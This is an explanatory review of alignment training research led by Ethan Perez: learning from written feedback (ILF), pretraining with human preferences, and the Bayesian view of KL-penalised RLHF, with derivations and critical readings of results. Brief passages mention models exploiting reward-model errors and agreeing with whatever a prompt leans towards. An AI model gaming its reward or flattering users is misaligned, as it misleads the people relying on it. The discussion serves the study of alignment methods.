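# Ethan Perez's work on learning from language feedback and pretraining with human preferences

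## The standard RLHF recipe and the two changes proposed to it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write text that people prefer. People compare pairs of the model's outputs, a separate model learns to predict which output they will choose, and the language model is then trained to score highly on those predictions. In 2022 and 2023, Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, was last author on papers that proposed two changes to this method. Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) replaces the comparisons with written criticism and trains the model on outputs revised to address it. Pretraining with human feedback (PHF) uses preference scores in the first and longest stage of training, when models usually learn to imitate whatever their training text contains.

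### The papers and their authors

The work on written criticism came first. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper first posted that April, tested the idea on summaries of Reddit posts, with only 100 pieces of feedback that the researchers wrote themselves. Two larger follow-ups appeared in March 2023. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired annotators, collected feedback on 5,000 summaries and named the method. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) applied it to short Python programs. The two author lists are nearly identical, and the group later merged the results into one journal article, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), published in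 Transactions on Machine Learning Research in February 2024.

The pretraining work is a single paper, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, which Korbak, Shi and colleagues posted in February 2023 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year.

Perez is last author on all five papers, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher in machine learning. On each of the three 2023 papers, Perez and the lead author were both corresponding authors. Perez's listed affiliation in 2022 was New York University; by 2023 Perez also listed the AI safety research organisation FAR AI and the AI company Anthropic. The lead authors were Jérémy Scheurer for summarisation, Angelica Chen for code and Tomasz Korbak for pretraining. In the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) credits Perez with "the initial, high-level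 idea" for the pretraining paper and reports that Korbak turned it into an experimental design, wrote the codebase and the paper, and ran most of the experiments with help from Kejian Shi.

### From imitation to reward

Both lines of work start from the standard RLHF recipe, whose first stage is pretraining. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to make each token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, as probable as possible given the tokens before it. This objective, called maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), trains the model only to imitate the text. If the text contains insults, falsehoods and buggy code, a model that imitates it well will produce some of each.

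Then come the comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same conversation and marks the better one. From many such choices developers train a reward model, which gives any text $x$ a single number $r(x)$. With $x_1$ standing for the preferred text of a pair and $x_2$ for the other, training maximises the average of

$$\log \sigma\big(r(x_1) - r(x_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores amount to a prediction that annotators will split evenly, and a gap of 2 to a prediction that 88% will choose the higher-scoring text. Only the gap counts. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing.

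In the last stage the language model generates texts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards texts that score well. Left alone, this would pull the model a long way from ordinary language, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting. With $\pi_0$ for the pretrained model and $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, the objective is

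$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta, \pi_0).$$

The first term is the expected reward of the model's own outputs. The second is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the divergence is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(x) - \log \pi_0(x)$ over texts that $\pi_\theta$ generates. KL divergence is asymmetric, and in this direction it is large when the model writes things that the pretrained model would almost never have written, but stays fairly small when the model merely stops writing some of the things it used to.

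The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches RLHF as a system of preferences, a reward model and KL-constrained optimisation. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as one of a family of preference-based methods, some of which skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which grades outputs using a test suite or a known solution (Ye and Benton, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, 2026). Human preferences still matter most for work that no program can grade, such as fiction or research plans.

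### Why the KL penalty makes it Bayesian

If $\beta$ were zero, the optimal model would produce the highest-scoring text every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would not prevent it, and nobody wants a model that can write only one thing. Researchers had already seen milder versions, with repetitive and less fluent text, in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

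The penalty changes what the best model is. Write the KL divergence out as an average of log ratios, collect the terms, and the objective becomes

$$J(\theta) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

$Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to one, and training doesn't change it. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the optimal model is $\pi^*$, the pretrained distribution with each text's probability multiplied by its exponentiated reward and then rescaled.

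Suppose the pretrained model answers a prompt with an insult 20% of the time and a polite reply 80% of the time, and the reward model scores the insult 0 and the polite reply 1. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy still gives the insult about 8% of the time. With $\beta = 0.25$, that falls below 0.5%. But a much lower $\beta$ brings back collapse. At $\beta = 0.01$, if two replies are equally likely under the pretrained model and score 1.1 and 1.0, the optimal policy gives the first about 22,000 times as often as the second.

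The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief by multiplying it by the weight of new evidence. The prior here is the pretrained model, which gives a distribution over text before accounting for preferences. The exponentiated reward is the evidence about what people want, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior, the distribution after accounting for that evidence. Reinforcement learning approximates the posterior by searching for the closest distribution that the network can represent, a procedure statisticians call variational inference.

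The idea and the central proof were Korbak's, with Perez and Buckley advising on how to frame them. The mathematics was not new. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence again, credits the 2022 paper for discussing it, and notes that researchers who treat control as a form of inference already knew the result. Korbak and colleagues added an argument about language models. Reward maximisation degenerates without the KL term, while other methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution work well without being reinforcement learning. They attributed RLHF's success to the divergence and concluded that reinforcement learning is a poor formal framework for finetuning language models.

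That conclusion is less certain than the proof. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) endorses the Bayesian reading but adds that explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a set distance. Stopping early also limits divergence, so this doesn't refute the argument, but it suggests that real training runs don't produce the exact posterior in the formula. Korbak and colleagues also conceded that their account could not explain why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and that it gave little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$.

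The more durable part is deciding which distribution the developer wants separately from how to get samples from it. Reinforcement learning is then one of several ways to get those samples, and both ILF and PHF use others.

Best-of-N sampling is another way to use the reward model, and it needs no further training of the language model. The language model generates N outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Increasing N has roughly the same effect as lowering $\beta$. The method requires N times as much generation on every request, and it can only select from outputs the model would sometimes have produced anyway. In their 2023 paper, Scheurer and colleagues used best-of-64 sampling, rather than a full RLHF run, as the comparison-based baseline for ILF.

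### The complaint about pretraining

The formula for the optimum still contains $\pi_0$, so finetuning has to outweigh whatever the model learned in pretraining. In their 2023 paper, Korbak and colleagues describe the standard practice as "learning and then unlearning undesirable behavior", and they doubt that the unlearning is very thorough. Their main reason is that it is hard to make large language models forget their training data, and earlier studies had found that this gets harder as models get larger.

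Imitation also teaches subtler faults than bad language. In a post that accompanied *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Samuel Bowman and Perez note that the most likely continuation of a prompt is often not the one the person who wrote it would want. A good imitator continues buggy code with more buggy code, and it tends to agree with whatever opinion a prompt leans towards. Such failures can get worse as models improve at prediction, because the models also get better at imitating faults.

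Korbak and colleagues proposed marking offending text as bad rather than deleting it before training, so that the model learns from it without copying it. They cite evidence that thorough filtering damages a model's abilities, and that less varied data can make the model less robust and more biased.

The post acknowledges that strong evidence was lacking for its premise that models retain what they learn early. It calls this premise the Fresh Start Hypothesis, that desirable behaviour is easier to learn than undesirable behaviour is to forget. The studies of forgetting mostly trained models on a new task, with an objective that did not penalise the old behaviour. Alignment finetuning does train against the old behaviour, and the post leaves open whether larger models still resist forgetting more in that case.

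Chen and colleagues shared part of this diagnosis. In their 2023 paper, they suspected that models write faulty programs largely because most of their pretraining data is unfiltered code from the internet, which contains bugs. But they did not change pretraining and instead looked for a better training signal to use after it.

### The complaint about comparisons

A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information. Scheurer and colleagues made this objection in 2022, and Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) still describe the usual training signal as "a single bit of information per rollout" in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. A rollout is one complete attempt by the model.

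A label recording which of two outputs an annotator prefers carries at most one bit, and real labels carry less because annotators disagree. In the 2023 study by Scheurer and colleagues, two annotators made the same choice on 70% of selected pairs of summaries. If both applied the same standard and made mistakes independently and equally often, each would be wrong on about 18% of pairs, and each label would carry only about 0.3 bits. Annotators may instead disagree because they want different things, in which case it is unclear what the label measures.

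Because a preference label carries so few bits, it also leaves the reason for the choice unclear. The post *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, in which the ILF group presented the method to AI safety researchers, gives an example from a game. A person watches two attempts and prefers the one in which the character ran to the right and reached the goal. The label is the same whether the person liked that the character reached the goal or that it ran right. A model that learns to run right will do well until the goal is on the left. One written sentence saying that the character should have run to the goal would make the reason clear.

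More comparisons would also remove the ambiguity, provided some of them put the goal elsewhere. The complaint is therefore about how many comparisons it takes, and whether anyone thinks to collect the ones that distinguish the two explanations. *LILO* (2025) gives a rough idea of how written feedback compares with pairwise comparisons in another field, Bayesian optimisation, where a program searches for the settings a decision-maker likes best. It finds that a single written message can do better than 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons, with the largest advantage at the start of the search, when the program had the least information. *LILO* did not involve finetuning a language model, so its result shows that the effect can be large, but not how large it would be for ILF.

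According to the ILF post, good language feedback is also much harder to collect than comparisons, and a trained reward model can score new outputs without further human work, whereas ILF needs a separate written criticism for each output it improves. That criticism is worth the effort only if a model can act on it, which most models could not do in 2022.

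## How imitation learning from language feedback works and what it achieved

ILF turns written criticism into ordinary training examples. In one exercise from the code experiments by Chen and colleagues, the model had to write a Python function that adds up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. Its program sorted the list and added the first three entries. That works for the sample list in the task, which has no negative numbers, but fails if a list contains one. The feedback was that the code summed the three smallest numbers rather than the three smallest positive ones, and that it "needs to disregard negatives and 0." The corrected program is the same except for one added line that removes zeros and negative numbers.

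A full round of ILF has five steps:

1. The model in training produces an output for some input, such as a program for an exercise or a summary of a post.
2. A person reads the output and writes what is wrong with it.
3. A refinement model receives the input, the output and the criticism, and generates several revised outputs.
4. A scoring rule picks one of these refinements.
5. Developers finetune the original model to produce the chosen refinement from the input alone.

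The last step leaves out the criticism so that the finetuned model learns to write the better version at the first attempt, without feedback from users. In the next round, people criticise the model's new outputs, so the new training data are based on the mistakes that remain.

The scoring rule depends on the task. For code, the researchers asked for feedback only on programs that failed the exercise's unit tests (small automatic checks of what a function returns), and kept only refinements that passed. Summaries have no such test, so Scheurer and colleagues assumed that every first summary could be improved and prompted an instruction-following model to judge whether each refinement incorporated the feedback. The score was the model's probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

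### The derivation

The 2023 papers derive this procedure from a target distribution, much as the Bayesian reading of RLHF does. For an input $c$, the target gives each output $x$ a probability that grows with its reward $R$:

$$p^*_c(x) \propto e^{\beta R(x,c)}.$$

Here $\beta$ multiplies the reward, whereas in the RLHF formula it divided it, so a large $\beta$ now means a target concentrated on the best outputs. Training should bring the model $\pi_\theta$ close to the target by minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*_c, \pi_\theta)$, averaged over inputs. Only one part of that divergence depends on the model:

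$$L_c(\theta) = -\sum_x p^*_c(x)\,\log \pi_\theta(x \mid c).$$

This is the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for finetuning on examples. If developers could draw examples from the target, they could simply finetune on them.

They can't, so the derivation turns to importance sampling, which draws from an easier distribution $q_c$ and weights each sample by $p^*_c(x)/q_c(x)$ to correct for the difference. In ILF, $q_c$ is the refinement process itself. With $x_0$ for the first output, $f$ for the feedback, $x_1$ for the refinement and $\pi_\psi$ for the refinement model,

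$$q_c(x_1) = \sum_{x_0,\,f} \pi_\theta(x_0 \mid c)\; p(f \mid c, x_0)\; \pi_\psi(x_1 \mid c, x_0, f).$$

Good feedback brings $q_c$ closer to the target, so fewer samples are wasted. Computing $q_c(x_1)$ is infeasible because it would require summing over every possible first output and all possible feedback on it. The researchers therefore assume that $q_c$ is the same for all the sampled refinements, which makes the weights proportional to $e^{\beta R}$. They then divide the weights by their sum so that they add up to one.

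If two refinements score 0.9 and 0.6, they get weights of 57% and 43% with $\beta = 1$, and 95% and 5% with $\beta = 10$. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the better one's weight approaches 100% and the loss reduces to $-\log \pi_\theta(x_1^* \mid c)$ for the best refinement $x_1^*$, which the algorithm minimizes in its last step.

The researchers justify the equal-probability assumption on the grounds that human feedback is good enough to make all the refinements about equally good. But equal quality doesn't imply equal probability, and a model may produce one repair fifty times as often as another that works just as well. This hardly matters for summaries, since in the limit a refinement with a strictly higher score is selected regardless of its probability. It matters for code because every program that passes the tests scores 1. The researchers picked one passing program at random for each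 exercise, so the repairs that the refinement model generates most often turn up more often than they would under the target.

The infinite $\beta$ is also hard to reconcile with an advantage the papers mention, that ILF, unlike reinforcement learning, aims at a varied distribution of good outputs. In that limit, the target contains only the outputs with the top score.

ILF differs more clearly from RLHF in the direction of the KL divergence it minimizes. RLHF averages over the model's own outputs, while ILF averages over outputs from the target distribution. ILF's direction penalizes the model for giving too little probability to any good answer, even if covering them all means producing some bad ones. ILF's target also depends only on the reward, unlike RLHF's optimum, which includes the pretrained model. ILF instead uses the pretrained model as the starting point for finetuning.

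### Which models could follow feedback

The method needs a refinement model that can act on criticism. To find out which models could, Scheurer and colleagues generated sentences with up to ten insults and told GPT-3 models of four sizes to remove one, two or three of them and change nothing else. For example, a model had to remove "jerk" from "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot". An output counted as correct only if it exactly matched the expected sentence.

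The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, did this 38.5% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model succeeded 8.2% of the time, and the two smallest less than 2%. Versions that OpenAI had finetuned to follow instructions did no better. The papers conclude that only the largest models incorporate feedback accurately, but "accurately" is a generous description of a model that failed a mechanical task more than 60% of the time. Exact matching is a harsh standard, however, and each model had only one attempt. The summarisation experiments all used the 175-billion-parameter models.

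### A hundred summaries in 2022

For the first experiment on real text, Scheurer and colleagues had InstructGPT, an instruction-following version of GPT-3, summarise 100 Reddit posts. They wrote feedback on the summaries themselves, and InstructGPT generated 20 refinements of each summary. The researchers then compared the refinements with the feedback using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each summary, they kept the refinement closest to the feedback, and they finetuned GPT-3 on these 100 refinements.

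They then compared summaries of 100 new posts with the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. The ILF model's win rate was 51.0% ± 5.0 (margins are standard errors), compared with 44.0% for GPT-3 finetuned on InstructGPT's unrevised summaries, 35.0% for InstructGPT itself, and 19.0% for GPT-3 without finetuning. Most of the gain over 19% therefore came from finetuning on any competent summaries, and the refinements added the last seven points. Compared directly with the model finetuned on unrevised summaries, the ILF model won 57.0% ± 5.0 of the time, less than one and a half standard errors above an even split. The researchers had also judged the summaries themselves. The pilot was promising, and they said they planned larger evaluations to confirm the results.

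### Five thousand summaries in 2023

For the larger study, Scheurer and colleagues hired 31 annotators through the data-labelling company Surge AI instead of writing the feedback themselves. For each of 5,000 posts, an annotator described the most important shortcoming of InstructGPT's summary. In 77% of cases the complaint was about coverage, usually that the summary left out something important. The annotators also wrote an ideal summary of each post, so the researchers could compare ILF with a strong baseline, finetuning directly on the human-written summaries. The data and evaluations together cost $40,000.

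Evaluators compared each model's summaries of 698 posts with new human-written ones. They preferred the ILF model's summary 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the model finetuned on human summaries, 27.3% for the model finetuned on InstructGPT's initial summaries, and 22.5% for InstructGPT without further finetuning. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points.

ILF's lead over InstructGPT is well supported, at nearly four standard errors of the difference, but its 2.4-point lead over finetuning on human summaries is only about one standard error if the errors are independent. In a second evaluation, annotators ranked the same summaries alongside different competitors, and ILF scored 36.0% against 35.4% for the model trained on human summaries. The two methods performed about equally, so the paper's claim that ILF outperforms finetuning on human summaries is too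 strong.

The tie is still surprising because the human summaries were much better. Evaluators preferred them to the initial summaries 83% of the time, against 69% for the refinements. The researchers had also tuned the training settings on the human summaries and reused them for ILF, which if anything favoured training on human summaries. They attribute the tie to refinements being easier for a model to imitate. GPT-3's average loss was 1.37 on the refinements and 1.61 on the human summaries, so the refinements were closer to what it would have written itself. Predictability alone doesn't explain the result, since the initial summaries had an even lower loss, 1.19, and made worse training data. Useful examples seem to need to be better than the model's own work but still easy enough for it to imitate.

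ILF saved annotators little time here. On a sample of posts, they took about 183 seconds on average to write feedback and 196 to write an ideal summary.

### Why 100 samples stopped being enough

The win rate against human-written summaries fell from 51% in 2022 to 31% in 2023, despite fifty times as much feedback. This was mostly because the 2023 comparison replaced the Reddit users' own summaries with new human-written ones, which evaluators preferred 72% of the time. The two win rates therefore can't be compared.

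With 100 samples, the 2022 model beat InstructGPT but the 2023 model did not, a difference that the change of opponent doesn't explain. In 2023, finetuning on 100 refinements gave a win rate of 19.6%, the same as finetuning on 100 initial summaries and below InstructGPT's 22.5%. The researchers suspect that the difference came from the feedback. Under their own instructions in 2022, feedback had to include how to improve the summary, while the hired annotators in 2023 could put their criticism however they liked. But the prompts, the training settings, the number of refinements and the judges had also changed, and no experiment separated the effects of these changes.

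The old method of selecting refinements, which chose the one most similar to the feedback, failed on the new feedback. The method works when the feedback describes the ideal text. A comment that the summary should mention the writer's divorce will resemble a summary that mentions it, but a comment that the summary is confusing won't resemble a clearer summary. On the 2023 data, evaluators preferred the refinement chosen by embedding similarity to a randomly chosen one 48.3% ± 3.0 of the time, no better than chance.

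The replacement, a yes-or-no question to an instruction-following model, won 56.0% ± 3.0 of the time when the researchers averaged the model's answers over five wordings, a modest gain. The much cruder rule of choosing the longest refinement did better, at 65.0% ± 2.7. Most complaints were about missing information, so length was probably a fair proxy for coverage. The researchers kept the model-based score because it could carry over to other tasks, which is reasonable, but it was not very good at selecting refinements on this one.

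### How much the feedback contributed

A model may improve a summary just because someone asks it to try again. To separate this effect from the effect of the feedback, the researchers had evaluators compare several kinds of revision with the initial summaries and check how often each kind addressed the most important point in the feedback.

| Summary | Preferred to the initial summary | Fixes the main criticism |
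|---|---|---|
| Refined without feedback | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Refined with feedback, chosen at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Refined with feedback, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Written by a human | 83.2% | 74.0% |

Feedback clearly changed what the model fixed, but its effect on overall quality was smaller. Simply asking for a better summary brought the win rate 9.4 points above an even split, and adding feedback raised it another 4.5 points. Selecting among refinements added 5.2 more. Part of that gain also came from the feedback, because the selection score measures whether a refinement incorporates it, but the researchers did not test selection among refinements written without feedback. The pattern was different in 2022, when refining without feedback did not help (50.3%) and feedback raised the win rate to 60.5%.

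The human summaries addressed the main criticism more often than any of the refinements did, although they were written only to summarise the post well. Even the best refinements failed to address it in more than 40% of cases, so the finetuned model did not learn from much of the annotators' feedback.

These comparisons all used a single round of ILF. A small trial tested repeated rounds, with 100 refinements in each. A model finetuned over three rounds did no better than one finetuned once on 300 first-round refinements (50.9% ± 1.9). Finetuning the original GPT-3 on the pooled refinements from all three rounds did better, at 55.6%, but pooling two rounds did not, at 48.9%. The researchers suspect that continued finetuning makes a model lose what it learned earlier. Whether ILF keeps improving a model over many rounds, as it was designed to, remains unknown.

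### Code

In the code experiments, unit tests checked whether programs were correct, so no one had to judge their quality. Chen and colleagues used CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, and Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a benchmark of 974 exercises for beginners. They sampled 30 programs per exercise, and for about 320 exercises all 30 failed. For each of these exercises, annotators chose one failed program, explained in one to four sentences what was wrong and how to fix it, and then fixed it themselves with as few edits as possible. Each pair of feedback and corrected program took 27 minutes on average and cost $23.

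Before finetuning, the CodeGen model could barely use this feedback. Given one worked example, it repaired a program in 2.0% of attempts and succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 13.8% of exercises. The 13.8% fell to 4.0% when the feedback came from a different exercise, so the model was making some use of the content. The researchers then finetuned a copy of the model on 44 human-written repairs. The copy succeeded in 19% of attempts and found at least one working repair for 61% of a further 128 exercises. Finetuning had partly made up for the model's small size, which the word-removal test suggested would be a barrier.

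The researchers finetuned a fresh CodeGen model on the 78 working programs from those 128 exercises. They tested it on 100 other exercises and measured pass@1, the chance that a single program passes every test, and pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten does. The comparison runs used the same training exercises with programs from other sources.

| Finetuning data | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
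| None | 26% | 59% |
| The benchmark's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Human-written repairs | 33% | 68% |
| ILF, refinement model trained on 44 repairs | 36% | 68% |
| ILF, refinements by GPT-3.5 | 34% | 68% |
| ILF, refinements by GPT-4 | 32% | 65% |

A ten-point gain from 78 short programs is large. The three-point lead over human repairs is much less certain, because the test had only 100 exercises and the paper gives no margins of error. Training on the benchmark's own solutions, which were also correct, did not raise pass@1. Chen and colleagues found that more of these solutions were very improbable under the original CodeGen model. They offer the same explanation as for the summaries, that a corrected version of the model's own attempt is easier to learn from than a solution written by someone else.

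ILF is supposed to need only feedback, but this refinement model was trained on human-written repairs. The last two rows of the table, which Chen and colleagues added in the 2024 journal version, suggest that this training is not essential. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the refinements for those runs after seeing only two worked examples, and the results were nearly as good. These runs are weaker evidence that the feedback itself helped, because GPT-4 could probably have solved many of these beginners' exercises without it. The journal version left the earlier pass rates unchanged, but the gain reported in its abstract is 14 points, up from 10 in the 2023 abstract, because the baseline changed from the model before finetuning (26%) to the model finetuned on the benchmark's solutions (22%).

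The more bugs a feedback comment covered, the lower the share of repairs that passed the tests. In a sample of 50, the human comments covered 1.8 bugs on average. Chen and colleagues suggest splitting up comments that cover several bugs and giving the refinement model one correction at a time. The programs in the study were also among the easier ones to fix, because annotators were told to pick, for each exercise, a failed attempt that looked relatively easy to correct.

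## How preferences were built into pretraining and what that achieved

ILF relies on people to criticise individual outputs. Pretraining uses far too much text for that, so in PHF a program scores every sentence or line of the training text. Korbak and colleagues tried five ways of using these scores in the training objective and compared them with standard pretraining.

### The objectives

Divide a document $x$ into segments $x^1, \dots, x^n$, which are sentences in prose and lines in code. A reward function gives each segment a score $R(x^i)$, higher for more acceptable text. Standard pretraining (MLE) ignores the scores. With $x^{<i}$ for the text before segment $i$, it maximises

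$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}}(x) = \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}).$$

Filtering does the same but skips any document whose average score, $\bar{R}(x)$, fails to exceed a cut-off $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Filt}}(x) = \mathbf{1}[\bar{R}(x) > t]\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}}(x).$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't.

The researchers kept the best-scoring quarter of the documents and trained on them about four times, so that the total amount of training stayed the same.

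Conditional training keeps all the text and puts a control token $c^i$ before each segment, "good" if the segment's score reaches the threshold and "bad" if it doesn't:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cond}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^n, x^n).$$

Unlikelihood training imitates the segments above the threshold and makes each token in the other segments less probable. With $x^i_j$ for the $j$-th token of segment $i$ and $h^i_j$ for all the text before that token,

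$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(x) = \sum_{R(x^i) > t} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) + \alpha \sum_{R(x^i) \le t} \sum_j \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid h^i_j)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second part.

The last two objectives come from offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded behaviour. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) imitates every segment but gives higher-scoring ones more weight:

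$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}}(x) = \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})\; e^{R(x^i)/\beta}.$$

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) bases the weight on how far the segment's score exceeds a prediction of that score, $V_\theta$, which the model learns to make at each token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWR}}(x) = \alpha \sum_{i,j} \log \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid h^i_j)\; e^{(R(x^i) - V_\theta(x^i_j))/\beta} - (1-\alpha) \sum_{i,j} \big(V_\theta(x^i_j) - R(x^i)\big)^2.$$

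The second sum trains the predictions, and $\alpha$ here balances the two parts.

### Conditional training on a short document

In the toxicity experiments, a sentence counted as good only if a classifier estimated its probability of being toxic at 0.00056 or less.

| Sentence | Toxicity score | Control token |
|---|---|---|
| The bus was late again. | 0.0004 | good |
| The driver is an idiot. | 0.95 | bad |
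| I was soaked when I got home. | 0.002 | bad |

The model then trains on this sequence:

> GOOD The bus was late again. BAD The driver is an idiot. BAD I was soaked when I got home.

Training is ordinary next-token prediction. The model still has to predict "idiot", so it learns how people use the word, but it learns to expect such words after BAD. To generate text, the developer supplies GOOD and lets the model continue.

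The third sentence is harmless but still gets a "bad" token because the threshold is very strict. One of the researchers said in the discussion of their post that they had marked only about the safest 5% of sentences as good, so most ordinary writing is labeled "bad" along with the abuse.

Earlier work usually put a control token only at the start of each document. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging each segment worked substantially better. They left a random 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved the model's predictions of text from GPT-3 and had a negligible effect on alignment. When generating prose, they supplied GOOD once at the start and blocked both control tokens after that. For code, they blocked only BAD, let the model write GOOD before each new line, and deleted those tokens from the output.

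In the thesis, Korbak connects this method to the Bayesian reading of RLHF. Conditional training aims directly at a posterior,

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) \propto p(x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x),$$

where the prior $p(x)$ is the distribution of internet text and the scorer supplies the evidence. For a single sentence, $p(\text{good} \mid x)$ is either 0 or 1, so the target is internet text with the failing sentences taken out and the rest in their original proportions. A sentence gains nothing by scoring further above the threshold.

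The post compares this to quantilization, picking from the top few percent of options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Korbak and colleagues argue that a model trained this way is less likely to exploit mistakes in the reward model, because nothing pushes it to score higher and higher. They also point out that the model never generates its own training data, so it can't influence what it learns from. They present these as hypotheses that their experiments did not test.

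### Models, tasks and scorers

All the models had 124 million parameters and the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. Each trained on 3.32 billion tokens, about the best amount for that size according to published scaling laws. The prose came from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and the code from Python files on GitHub. There were three tasks, each with its own automatic scorer:

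- For toxicity, the reward was minus the probability of toxicity given by Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments that people had labelled.
- For personal information, it was minus the number of items per character found by Scrubadub, a detector that combines pattern matching with a model that recognises names.
- For Python style, it was minus the number of violations per character of PEP8, the language's style guide, found by the checker pycodestyle.

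These scorers are crude stand-ins for human preferences, even though the method's name includes "human feedback". Scrubadub's name recogniser picks out people, places and organisations, so a sentence about Napoleon in Moscow would count as a leak of personal information. The style checker tests features such as spacing, not whether the program works. Only the toxicity classifier was trained directly on people's judgments of what is acceptable.

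To measure misalignment, the researchers drew 4,096 unprompted samples from each model and scored them with the same scorers used on the training text. Reusing the scorers makes little difference for Python style, since the checker comes close to defining a violation. It is a bigger problem for toxicity, because insults that the classifier misses get a "good" token in training and then count as harmless in the evaluation too. In one of its tests, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) avoided this problem by filtering a model's outputs with one classifier and measuring their toxicity with another.

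The main measure of capability was the KL divergence from GPT-3, averaged over text that GPT-3 had generated. For code, the reference was Codex, a related model with 12 billion parameters. A low divergence means that the small model predicts the large model's text well. Korbak and colleagues point out that this measure favours MLE, because GPT-3 was itself trained to imitate internet text. A model that avoids insults diverges from GPT-3 even if it is just as capable. They therefore added three benchmarks: LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage; HumanEval, which tests the programs a model generates; and GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks for which they first finetuned each model.

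### Misalignment and capability

On toxicity, the average misalignment score was 0.0141 for MLE and 0.0011 for conditional training, almost 13 times lower. The improvement extended to the worst samples, where measures fell by about as much. With both conditional training and filtering, scores kept falling throughout training with no clear sign of levelling off, and the researchers concluded that more data would lower them further.

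Conditional training was also the only objective on the Pareto frontier in all three tasks. An objective is on the frontier if no other does better on misalignment or KL divergence without doing worse on the other measure. On toxicity, conditional training beat every other PHF objective on both measures. On Python style, filtering reached a lower misalignment score. Conditional training is described as strictly optimal on style in one of the paper's figure captions, but this contradicts the paper's text.

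Filtering had the best or second-best misalignment score on every task. On the personal information and Python style tasks, it also moved the model further from the reference model than any other objective did, plausibly because the model trained on only a quarter of the documents, repeated four times.

RWR and AWR barely improved on MLE's misalignment scores and made the models less capable. The settings explain much of RWR's failure. On toxicity, rewards ran from −1 to 0 and $\beta$ was 1, so a sentence that was certainly toxic still got 37% of the weight of a clean one. On the other two tasks, $\beta$ was 10 and the rewards were small fractions, so all the weights were close to 1 and the objective was almost identical to MLE's. The researchers tried several settings and kept the best, but these methods might have done better with rewards on a different scale.

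Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but had only a small effect on the other two tasks. It also lowers the probability of every token in a failing segment, including harmless ones such as "The" and "driver" in "The driver is an idiot".

The GLUE averages measure how much general language ability each objective preserved. The margins are standard deviations over three repeats of the finetuning, so they don't include random variation between pretraining runs.

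| Objective | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| MLE | 72.1 ± 0.7 | 72.1 ± 0.7 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 ± 0.6 | 72.5 ± 0.9 |
| Filtering | 71.0 ± 0.5 | 71.4 ± 0.6 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 ± 0.4 | 72.9 ± 0.6 |
| AWR | 66.0 ± 0.8 | 72.7 ± 0.4 |
| RWR | 58.2 ± 1.6 | 70.1 ± 2.3 |

A model with no pretraining scored 53.4, so RWR lost most of the benefit of pretraining in the toxicity task. RWR's batches in that task were 16 times as large as MLE's, so it made far fewer updates on the same text, which may explain part of the drop. Conditional training stayed close to MLE on GLUE and was slightly more accurate than MLE on LAMBADA in both prose tasks.

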